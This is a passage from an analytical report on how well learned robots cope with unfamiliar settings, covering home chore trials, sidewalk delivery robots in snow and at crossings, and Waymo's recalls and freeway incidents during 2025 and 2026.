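| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | None |
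| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | None |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | None |

Even the better-supported entries cover only some kinds of novelty. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested a nearly full dishwasher against a nearly empty one, or dried food against fresh. These ordinary differences can arise from one evening to the next in the same kitchen, and a trial that moves from home to home could miss them.

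The review found no evidence that Figure's tidying skills transferred to new locations. Helix 2.5 has since provided such evidence for three chores. But the 9 percent result also supports the warning, because it shows that a robot's success in familiar rooms can be a poor guide to its success in new ones.

The review's examples from Google DeepMind include plugging in cables and lacing shoes, but no housework in unfamiliar homes. The shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70 percent of the time on an easy version of the task after learning from 2,000 demonstrations, and 40 percent of the time on a messier version after learning from 3,000.

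Some robots have worked for months outside their makers' laboratories, mostly in businesses. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. This is far more evidence of reliability than any home trial provides, but commercial towels are nearly uniform. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and said many unusual cases required a remote operator.

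Rivière and Denain's review is an independent judgement but not an independent test, because it relied heavily on developers' own demonstrations. Outside testing has problems too. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot policies. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams often failed to complete all their assigned evaluations, which could bias the results if teams can choose which comparisons to finish. No outside group seems to have repeated anything like Figure's trial in homes.

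### Robots in customers' hands

The best-known robot on sale to households in 2026 is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO was due to reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It would not be fully autonomous at first, and operators would control it remotely, which raised privacy concerns. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that NEO was already on sale and was controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

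When a person is controlling the robot, a completed chore is little evidence of how well the robot's policy works. The person recognizes an unfamiliar drawer and works out how to open it, and the robot carries out the movements. The most useful data would be how many minutes of each working hour the operator is in control, and the reasons for taking over. There seems to be no public record of this for NEO, nor any systematic record of its failures in customers' homes.

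The hardware may be ahead of the software. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that NEO's new hands have touch sensing and force control, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores. Rivière and Denain thought an earlier demonstration of NEO watering plants did not look autonomous.

Promotional videos often leave it unclear whether a robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, had a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, and five had no statement either way. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check.

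Physical Intelligence sells to developers instead of households. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that began offering the company's latest models in October. Customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model on them and use it to run their robots. The company says its models reduce the data needed for a new setting, but it doesn't claim that they eliminate the need.

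### Checking whether a "new" home is new

A home can be new to a robot but very similar to one in its training. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, propose a method called RADAR to check this. It takes the first camera image and the instruction from a test, and uses the internal features of a VLA to find the most similar training demonstrations, typically 20 or 50. A model that understands images and text then compares each one with the test and lists the differences. The result is one of three labels:

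- In-distribution means that at least one demonstration looks much the same and contains the right movements.
- Visual generalization means that a demonstration contains the right movements, but the scene looks different.
- Behavioural generalization means that no demonstration contains the right movements.

Gao and colleagues tested RADAR on data whose correct labels they knew. With the strongest model they tried, it was right 92.5 percent of the time for picking up and placing objects, 73 percent for unzipping a lunch bag and 55 percent for folding a dress. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Folding a towel is more like folding a dress than moving a lemon, so RADAR may be least reliable for some of the chores that companies most like to demonstrate.

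RADAR can still catch mistakes. Applied to a collection of more than a million demonstrations, it detected people in the background of some tests that researchers had labelled in-distribution, and labelled those tests as visual generalization instead.

Anyone using RADAR needs access to the training data, which companies usually keep to themselves. Figure did its own check, and according to 腾讯科技, an AI model and human reviewers confirmed that the toys, towels and bedding in the trial did not appear in the recordings of the three chores. That check does not cover Index. 爱范儿 reports that none of the tested tasks made up more than 1.90 percent of the Index data used in pretraining, but a small share can still mean many hours of recordings. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.90 percent of one day's collection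 would be about 960 hours.

Figure is also trying to collect video from a wide range of homes. Its *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units. If a robot works because its training included a similar flat, the customer has no reason to mind, but the success is weaker evidence of how the robot would handle something that no flat in the collection contained.

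### A familiar drawer and an unfamiliar latch

Suppose a robot has learned to open drawers with bar handles, and its owner moves to a flat with the same drawers under a green worktop. If the drawer is in the same place relative to the robot, the old movements still work. RADAR should find the earlier demonstrations and label the task as visual generalization. The π0.5 trials give some reason to expect the robot to succeed.

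If the drawer were ten centimetres lower, none of the recorded movements would be exactly right. By RADAR's definition, the task would then require behavioural generalization, although the robot would only have to reach a little further down. A drawer with a visible twist latch would get the same label, even though the robot would have to turn the latch before pulling. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't distinguish small adjustments from substantially different behaviour. A robot would need to make at least small adjustments in nearly every real home, so the label alone is a poor guide to how difficult a task is.

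A child-safety latch inside the drawer is harder. The drawer looks ordinary from the outside, but when the robot pulls the handle, it stops after two centimetres, and the robot has to press down a hidden catch while pulling. RADAR would probably get this wrong because it uses only the image from before the robot moves. Gao and colleagues describe the same limitation for tasks such as precise insertion.

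If the robot keeps pulling, it still scores one point out of four under the system used for π0.5, for picking up the object it was supposed to put away. It would score zero under Figure's rule for whole tasks.

Success with one latch is weak evidence of success with another. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key, but Rivière and Denain noticed that it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had been trained on that particular lock. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of the challenge that included this task says he wildly underestimated what such robots could do. He also explains that someone first steers the robot through each task hundreds of times. An owner with one unusual latch is unlikely to do that.

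### Events that a home trial leaves out

These trials provide good evidence about ordinary variety, such as different sofas, bedding and room sizes, but thirty homes in one part of California don't represent the world's housing. Rented homes may also be tidier than lived-in ones. The companies chose the chores, and testers set up the room before each trial, whereas a robot in a family's home has to start from whatever mess the family left the day before.

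Rare events are mostly missing from the trials. If something unusual happens during one chore in a thousand, there is about a two in three chance that it never happens in 420 independent trials. Snow blowing in through an open door is even less likely to turn up, since snow is very rare in most of the Bay Area.

A child doing something unexpected is more common, but a rented test home probably has no child in it. Physical Intelligence filmed people interfering with π0.5 while it worked. The company's post describes the model as able to handle such disturbances but gives no success rate. The model's commands went to simple motor controllers without any separate collision detection, so avoiding a toddler's hand would depend on the model itself.

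Counting only finished chores would also penalize a robot for responding correctly to a burst pipe. If water spreads across the floor while a robot is folding towels, the robot should stop and alert someone. Under this scoring rule, it would fail the trial for doing so, while a robot that kept folding in the water could pass.

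## Field observation of sidewalk robots in snow and at crossings

Sidewalk delivery robots encounter many events that home trials leave out, because they work among strangers, whatever the weather. Observers in Estonia and the United States mostly saw them get stuck on snow, kerbs and broken paving, and saw passers-by free them. Few of the documented failures clearly come from a learned policy misjudging something new. But such errors are hard to observe, because a robot that misjudges a gap in traffic and still gets across looks the same as one that judged it correctly.

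### How a robot crosses a street

Road crossings are the most complex part of a delivery, according to *Robots 'in the wild'* (2022), a guide from the delivery company Starship. The robot first has to get down from the pavement, and because its wheels are small, it needs a ramp or a low kerb. Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022) explains that the company maps each delivery area in advance and lets robots cross only at suitable places on the map.

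Next, the robot needs a signal or a gap in the traffic. At traffic lights it generally waits for green, and a passer-by may have to press the button for it, although some robots can communicate with the lights. Where there is no signal, the robot has to predict whether it can cross before a vehicle arrives. TLI Magazine's *Starship Technologies' Autonomous Delivery Cart* describes a patent application for using radar or lidar to predict the path of each moving object, instead of relying on lights or copying pedestrians.

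Starship's sensors detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 6.5 seconds. At 6 kilometres per hour, about its top speed, a robot crosses a 7-metre-wide street in 4.2 seconds. If the car was out of range when the robot set off, the robot can get across before it arrives. If the robot's wheels spin on snow and it moves at half that speed, it needs 8.4 seconds, so a road that looks empty may not be safe to cross.

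Doubt about whether to cross is easy to handle while the robot is still on the pavement. Radwan, Winterhalter and colleagues (2017), in *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?*, point out that a robot can wait at the kerb until the road is clear, whereas a car that did the same would endanger the traffic behind it. Starship's rule is "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." Staying put is also the robot's minimal risk condition until it leaves the kerb.

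Stopping in the road is dangerous. Digital Trends notes that a Starship robot stops when it meets an obstacle on the pavement, but has to learn a different behaviour for driveways and streets, where stopping blocks vehicles. Starship's robots sometimes start to cross, detect a car and quickly reverse. Reversing works near the kerb, but past the middle of the street the far side is closer, and if a parked van blocks the ramp there, the robot has no good option.

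Caution at the kerb can also cause problems. Drivers don't have to stop for a robot at a zebra crossing, and Starship's *Do I need to stop at zebra crossings for a robot?* says that the robot is unlikely to cross even if they do, because it still detects the car. The driver and the robot could then wait for each other for some time.

A waiting robot can also endanger other people. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, MacGregor and Young describe an incident in Pittsburgh in 2019. A wheelchair user had crossed a busy intersection, but a delivery robot, waiting in a spot that was safe for it, blocked the only place where she could get onto the pavement. She was still in the street when the traffic light turned green.

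### Judging the gap at unfamiliar intersections

Radwan and colleagues tested the decision to cross separately from the crossing itself. They parked a robot with laser scanners and car radars beside three crossings in Freiburg, Germany, on various days over two weeks. They cut the recordings into about 1,270 five-second samples, and people labelled each one as safe or unsafe. A program then learned to predict the label from the distance, speed and angle of nearby moving objects.

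The program was trained at two crossings with traffic lights. At a zebra crossing it had never seen, 98.6 percent of its "safe" verdicts were correct (its precision), and it recognized 82.8 percent of the safe moments (its recall). A wrong "safe" verdict can put the robot in front of a car, and missing safe moments makes it wait longer. A hand-written rule, which called a crossing unsafe if anything would arrive within 10 seconds at its current speed, had a precision of 65.6 percent.

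The 2017 method performed worse on other streets. Radwan, Burgard and Valada (2018) recorded eight more sequences at various intersections for *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing*. On these, its precision was 78.8 percent and its recall 60.7 percent. The team attributes this to traffic behaviour missing from the training recordings.

The new system, a neural network, predicts how everyone in view will move and also reads the pedestrian light. It raised precision on the eight sequences to 91.9 percent and recall to 82.3 percent. At another intersection, with fast traffic and a tram line, precision was 85.7 percent, so about one in seven "safe" classifications was wrong.

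Predicting movement mattered much more than reading the light. The system's precision on the eight sequences was 87.8 percent with only the movement predictions, compared with 53.1 percent with only the light. This is encouraging for robots that have to cross where there is no signal.

The robot can check again as it moves, and drivers can brake, so one wrong verdict in seven doesn't mean one collision in seven crossings. The labels are also partly subjective, since the team found that people disagree about when they would cross. Newer networks would probably do better. But the drop from 98.6 to 78.8 percent is a good reason not to trust a test at a single new crossing.

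### Newer models on simulated crossings

*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine learned navigation models on simulated pavements. The team comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Coco Robotics, which operated one of the robots that crashed in Chicago. In 100 of the scenarios, the robot had to use a crosswalk while pedestrians were also crossing. The models succeeded in 3.8 percent of these runs on average, and the best one succeeded in 13.6 percent.

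Liu and colleagues attribute this to the robot having to avoid people coming from more than one direction, stay within the crosswalk and find the ramp, all at once. The OpenPilot model, trained on 1,000 hours of sidewalk driving, succeeded in 95 percent of runs in which a pedestrian overtook it on a straight pavement, but it never completed a crossing among pedestrians. Training on more hours of ordinary driving may do little to improve how a robot handles crossings if few of those hours include one.

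The team generated simulated crossings, used a planning program to supply the correct movements, and fine-tuned the best of the nine models on these examples. The model's success rate rose from 13.6 to 69 percent on simulated crossings with pedestrians, and from zero to 40 percent in a small number of real trials.

Commercial robots should do much better than these figures suggest, because companies add maps, other sensors and remote staff, while the nine models steer using a single camera. On long simulated routes, OpenPilot failed 0.68 times per 100 metres, which would mean about 14 human takeovers on a 2-kilometre delivery. Starship's *7 million deliveries and counting* puts the autonomy of the company's robots at over 99 percent. If that is a share of distance, a person would control the robot for less than 20 metres of the same trip.

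Camera-only models also needed human help on real pavements. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), He, Ma and colleagues report that their model MIMIC needed four human interventions on a 400-metre route, while two versions of an older model needed 19 and 11. MIMIC, one of the nine models in *SidewalkBench*, completed 0.4 percent of that benchmark's crossings with pedestrians.

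### Stuck in the snow

A December 2021 video of seven delivery robots stuck on a snowy pavement in Estonia drew about 200,000 views, NDTV reported. The robots' engineers had probably anticipated snow, since most delivery robots in Tallinn, the capital, belong to Starship, which was founded in Estonia and would be familiar with snow. Small wheels can lose their grip in deep snow even if the policy has trained on it.

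Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied how people in Tallinn responded to sidewalk robots. They observed people on the street, took notes on their own encounters with the robots and analyzed online content. People helped stuck robots without being asked, and the paper discusses whether people did this partly because they saw the robots as cute and helpful. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) describes earlier research in which passers-by cleared the snow in front of a robot or gave it a gentle push.

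Dobrosovestnova and colleagues consider human help a reasonable way to deal with such difficulties, but they question the ethics of a commercial service that depends partly on unpaid strangers. This help also makes the robots look more capable than they are, because a delivery still counts if a stranger had to push the robot, and the customer may never know.

Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* describes a police patrol that found a robot at a crosswalk, unable to move forwards or backwards in the snow. The robot freed itself just as an officer got out to help, and the police then stopped the traffic so that it could cross. The police wrote that no car had stopped for it. By Starship's own description, one driver stopping might not have been enough. If the robot had got stuck a few metres further on, it would have been in the path of the cars.

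Another delivery robot, REV-1, did drive through slush in a video described by The Spoon, a food-technology news site. The site concluded that the robot could probably handle such conditions, but acknowledged that the video showed no turns, hills or traffic. The video is fair evidence that the robot's wheels grip in slush, but not that it can judge a gap in traffic when both it and the cars need longer to stop.

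### Near-misses on a campus

Northern Arizona University has had Starship robots since 2019. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, filmed ten sites on the university's shared paths for five days. For each encounter, they measured the time between one party leaving a point on the path and the other reaching it. They called an encounter dangerous if that time was less than 1.5 seconds.

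Policy Options reports 40 dangerous near-misses and 60 moderate ones, most of them the robots' fault. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?* adds that the elapsed time was zero in 12 instances, meaning a collision. The more serious conflicts mostly occurred when a robot crossed in front of a pedestrian or overtook one. The pedestrian, rather than the robot, often took evasive action.

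"Dangerous" may be too strong a word for many of these encounters. Traffic engineers use the same measure for cars, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres in 1.5 seconds, while a robot at its campus speed of four miles per hour covers 2.7 metres. People on a busy path often pass closer than that. The 12 collisions are harder to dismiss, although the study did not set out to measure injuries.

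The study also took place on paths without car traffic, so it can't show how well the robots cross roads. Robots and people there got in each other's way mainly on narrow paths and where paths meet.

People also do much of the collision avoidance elsewhere. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), Cheon and Shin walked alongside delivery robots in crowded streets and found that people consistently gave way, while the robots rarely did. A policy trained mostly on encounters with people who give way has few examples of anyone who doesn't, and drivers are less likely to give way than pedestrians.

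### Routes that robots could not finish

In October 2021, students in San José, California, followed Kiwibot robots at a distance to avoid influencing passers-by. Alexander (2022) reports in *Robots Among Us* that they watched for nine hours downtown and three in a shopping mall. In nine hours of observation, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, an average of one mishap every 45 minutes. Bystanders rescued them every time. In one case, construction workers freed a robot from wires on their site.

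The robots hit nobody, but there were close calls. Some of the most worrying involved fast-moving drivers and cyclists who did not see the small robot. The robots also stopped and started seemingly at random, which left people unsure what to expect.

Novelty probably doesn't explain most of these mishaps. Downtown, the robots followed memorized routes along wide, well-kept, uncrowded pavements. Street conditions change from day to day, so even a memorized route can contain surprises, but a robot that needs rescuing this often on such a route probably also has trouble with things it has met before.

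Streetsblog USA's *'Pedestrian Delivery Robots' Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* describes problems in Kiwibot's pilots in San José, Detroit, Pittsburgh and Miami-Dade County. In Detroit, robots struggled to cross a wide road because the walk signal was too short and they could not use the central island. In one Pittsburgh neighbourhood, cracked pavements, overgrown bushes and parked cars kept them from operating. Some streets in the pilot cities had no ramp on one or both sides. Drivers hit the robots on several occasions.

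The robots may have had trouble with the short signal in Detroit partly because they were slow to detect it or hesitated while crossing. Kiwibot capped their speed at four miles per hour, which is faster than a brisk walk, so a robot that set off promptly and kept going should have crossed sooner than most pedestrians.

Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, observed the Pittsburgh robots among pedestrians. Two of the team discuss the pilot in Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Could Clear Snow, Assist at Crosswalks, Monitor Sidewalks for Traffic* (2024), which describes robots falling into planters and shows one caught in a grate. They explain that campuses are easier because walkways are better maintained and people are more willing to accommodate a robot. A robot's good record on a campus is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in a city.

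### Why three sensors missed the same glass

Both robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters in March 2026 had several kinds of sensor. Serve Robotics' chief executive said in an article GRASP Lab reposted that when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the mistake. But clean glass lets light through, so every sensor that works by light can miss it for the same reason. If three sensors each missed a pane of glass once in 100 times, independently of one another, all three would miss it once in a million times. If they missed it for the same reason, the rate could be close to once in 100.

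Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass. Sound doesn't pass through glass as light does, so an echo can reveal a pane even if it gives little detail about the shape. This is a better safeguard than another camera because it is unlikely to miss the same pane that the first camera missed.

The companies' own fixes are narrower. Serve's slowdown applies only near bus shelters, and Coco told its remote operators never to drive through one, even when the way looks clear. Neither fix would necessarily help with a glass door left open across the pavement.

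Coco said its robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries without another incident of this kind. One crash in a million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about five crashes per million miles, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The table gives the most likely cause of each case, but several are uncertain.

| Case | Most likely cause | Reason for doubt |
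| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots stuck in snow, Estonia | Physically unable | Someone, or some program, chose to send them out |
| Robots stuck or tipped over, San José | Physically unable | A better route might have avoided the obstacle |
| Short walk signal, Detroit | Physically unable | The robot may have hesitated |
| Blocked pavements and missing ramps | Physically unable | Little |
| Wheelchair user blocked, Pittsburgh | Bad decision about where to wait | The robot may not have recognized the wheelchair |
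| Serve robot in bus shelter, Chicago | Not registered | It could also have driven more slowly |
| Coco robot in bus shelter, Chicago | Bad decision by a person | The glass was hard to detect |
| Coco robots crowding a pavement, Chicago | Fleet scheduling | Little |

The last case happened at the end of August 2026. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several robots changed their routes at the same time while leaving their station. Each robot may have been driving well, and a better schedule, rather than more varied training, would have prevented the jam.

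Larger wheels would do more for the first few cases than better learning. Learning could still help a robot recognize snow too deep for its wheels and turn back before it got stuck. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a field study in which a robot showed passers-by an explanation of what it was unsure about, such as a pile of leaves or a puddle. People helped it 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had read the explanation first.

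### Trips that nobody counted

Observers can describe failures in detail, but they usually can't estimate how often they happen. Starship says its robots make about 150,000 road crossings a day. If one crossing in 100,000 went badly wrong, that would still be about 550 a year. The few crossing incidents that reached the news are consistent with that rate, but also with one ten times lower or higher, because nobody knows what share of incidents was filmed.

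Viral videos also favour failures that last long enough to film. Seven robots stuck in the snow stay there while someone takes out a phone. A robot that pulls out too close to a car is gone in seconds, and if the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to film. The evidence from the street therefore probably overstates how many failures involve wheels rather than judgement.

Small pilots may not include any rare events. Participants in Kiwibot's four pilots reported no significant conflicts with pedestrians, but each city had fewer than ten robots, some of them on routes with few people. Chicago, which has about 100 robots, added a category for them to its 311 service line in December 2025. Residents can use it to complain, but it doesn't count the trips that went well.

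Outsiders could settle many of the doubtful cases with the robots' logs, but they rarely get to see them. Most public information about why the Chicago robots hit the glass comes from the companies that operate them. In San José there may be no logs to examine, because the city did not allow the robots to record anything during the pilot, a rule that protected the privacy of passers-by.

A project in Stockholm may produce better evidence. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year study that follows Starship's robots with video cameras through a district with narrow pavements, complex intersections, snow, ice and dark winters. Starship, the city and the national transport agency are partners in the project. In the first few months, the team saw Christmas tree sellers affect the robots' routes and noted that cars sometimes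 react to the robots unpredictably. The team also concluded that cities and operators may need guidelines for sharing the robots' data.

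## Incident records of driverless cars

Driverless cars leave a much fuller public record than sidewalk robots. In the United States, a company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a public report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Nearly all the cases below come from Waymo. By the company's count, its robotaxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but they have also mishandled power cuts, floods and closed lanes. These failures often involved several cars at once and sometimes happened after a repair.

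By December 2025, Waymo's cars had covered more than 100 million miles without a human driver, about a hundred times the distance Coco Robotics reported for its delivery robots. No other learned street robot in this account has travelled nearly as far. The cars' software is only partly learned, though, because engineers wrote many of its assumptions by hand.

Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall means new software or a new restriction. It usually covers every car that could have the same fault, so a recall of 3,791 vehicles may follow a mistake by one car.

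### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. According to Waymo's post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

A car occasionally sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before it goes. During the power cut these requests spiked, the staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

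The cars had detected the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them, but the confirmation step failed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, when fewer cars needed an answer at the same time.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo had explained the jams. Smith speculated that the mobile network might have failed, that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo later confirmed a backlog but didn't explain how its staff handled the queue. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free these cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case.

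Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could pass dark signals more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests for help in the next power cut, but it would do less in a different event that caused the whole fleet to send requests.

### Why rare events strike a whole fleet together

A backlog can form quickly when cars request help faster than people can answer. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each asks for help once in every 100 minutes of driving, which makes about 10 requests a minute. Fifteen people who each need a minute per request can answer 15 a minute, so at this rate cars seldom wait.

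Now a power cut doubles how often each car requests help. At first 20 requests arrive every minute, but the staff can answer only 15, so the queue grows. It stops growing only when a quarter of the fleet is standing still, because the remaining 750 cars then send 15 requests a minute. Each stopped car waits about 17 minutes.

These numbers are invented, and a real jam could be worse, since a stopped car may block others that then need help too.

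Even without a shared help desk, cars can fail together because they run much the same software. Several cars that meet the same conditions are likely to make the same mistake. Waymo lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, 12 of them on two days.

Human drivers meet the same floods and dark signals, and the power cut caused gridlock among them too. But they differ in habits and experience, and some stay at home, so one driver's misjudgement is a poor predictor of what the next driver will do. When a Waymo car misjudges a situation, thousands of others may do the same.

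Five cars that drive past closure signs on the same day are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. An incident-free record also provides less evidence than its number of trials suggests, because the rule of three assumes that trials are independent.

### A car that detected the water and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which does not name the city, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, although the water was impassable. Waymo identifies loss of control as the danger of entering such a road.

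The car had detected the hazard, so the failure was in deciding how to respond. The report leaves the cause blank. The car might have underestimated the water's depth, or its software might have treated slowing down as an adequate response to deep water on a faster road, and these two faults would need different repairs.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the cars better at judging water. In a letter that May, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file a description of it.

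### Thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how the company's cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. This first happened in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and it happened there five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures that included better awareness of closures.

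On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones that marked them off. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. This leaves unclear whether each car made a bad decision, failed to recognize the zone, or both.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" near a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). His account is consistent with a car that had several things to avoid at once, but it can't show what the software was prioritizing.

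Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how cars in these zones respond to emergency vehicles and made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

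### November 2026

The cars entered closed lanes again on 5 November, when three of them drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 while they were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

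California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban covers both test cars and the passenger service (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It became public on 17 November, when *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the department considered the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped all its driverless freeway trips, which ran in five areas in California, Arizona, Florida and Texas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

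To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. The company can test the first two directly, but nobody can list every other hazard. The DMV will therefore have to decide how much evidence about listed hazards is enough to trust the cars with hazards that aren't listed.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. According to the brief account in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer.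 Waymo had already finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

Flooding disrupted driverless cars again the same week. On the morning of 18 November, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and water spouted from the manholes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open. The Machine Record, an incident registry, lists another car out of action at an intersection on Bayshore Boulevard (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the whole service at about 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had caused traffic jams by then.

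The Oak Street car stopped, as the San Antonio car should have done. This kept it out of the water but blocked a lane that other drivers needed. A human driver might have turned round or followed the traffic through a shallower part.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company stopped its Bay Area rides at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and the year's highest tides. The city was also asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel. Pausing in advance is a dependable safeguard against forecast weather, but not against floods that come without a forecast, such as those from a burst water main.

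### Which incidents came after a remedy

The freeway and flood incidents of November all happened after Waymo had taken some corrective action. The table also lists an older problem, in which cars stopped for school buses but drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing.

| Problem | Earlier remedy | Later incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School buses | Software update, complete by 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA |
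| Closed freeway lanes | Software update, complete by 29 June 2026 | Eight between 1 October and 6 November 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Further update on 6 November 2026 | Three on 9 November 2026 |
| Flooded roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April 2026 | Cars stuck in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 |

The freeway rows are the clearest. According to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the 6 November update was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction. Cones had also marked the closed lanes in May, but that doesn't prove that the same fault had returned, because a different fault could easily have put a car in the same place.

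It is also hard to tell whether the June software helped. Waymo lists 13 entries over the 38 days to 18 May, and 11 over the 40 days to 9 November, when the fleet was larger. These counts suggest little progress, although freeway miles may have grown much faster than the number of cars. The count in the November recall also starts on 1 October, so it excludes the summer.

The flood row is weaker evidence that a remedy failed. The April recall was about faster roads, where cars slowed but did not stop. The car on Oak Street did stop, so it did not show the defect Waymo had described. It is also unclear whether the company had installed a final remedy by then.

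The school-bus case has the longest history. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses and then moved off too early. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its update made the cars better than human drivers at this, but the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software. The cars could still be better than human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Further incidents in Austin in January 2026 led the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents, to investigate.

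In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus remedy had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency found that most reported incidents came after the remedy date. The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. NHTSA had opened its first investigation only a month before the update, and almost a year had passed since, so incidents had much more time to accumulate after the update than before it.

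### The crash record

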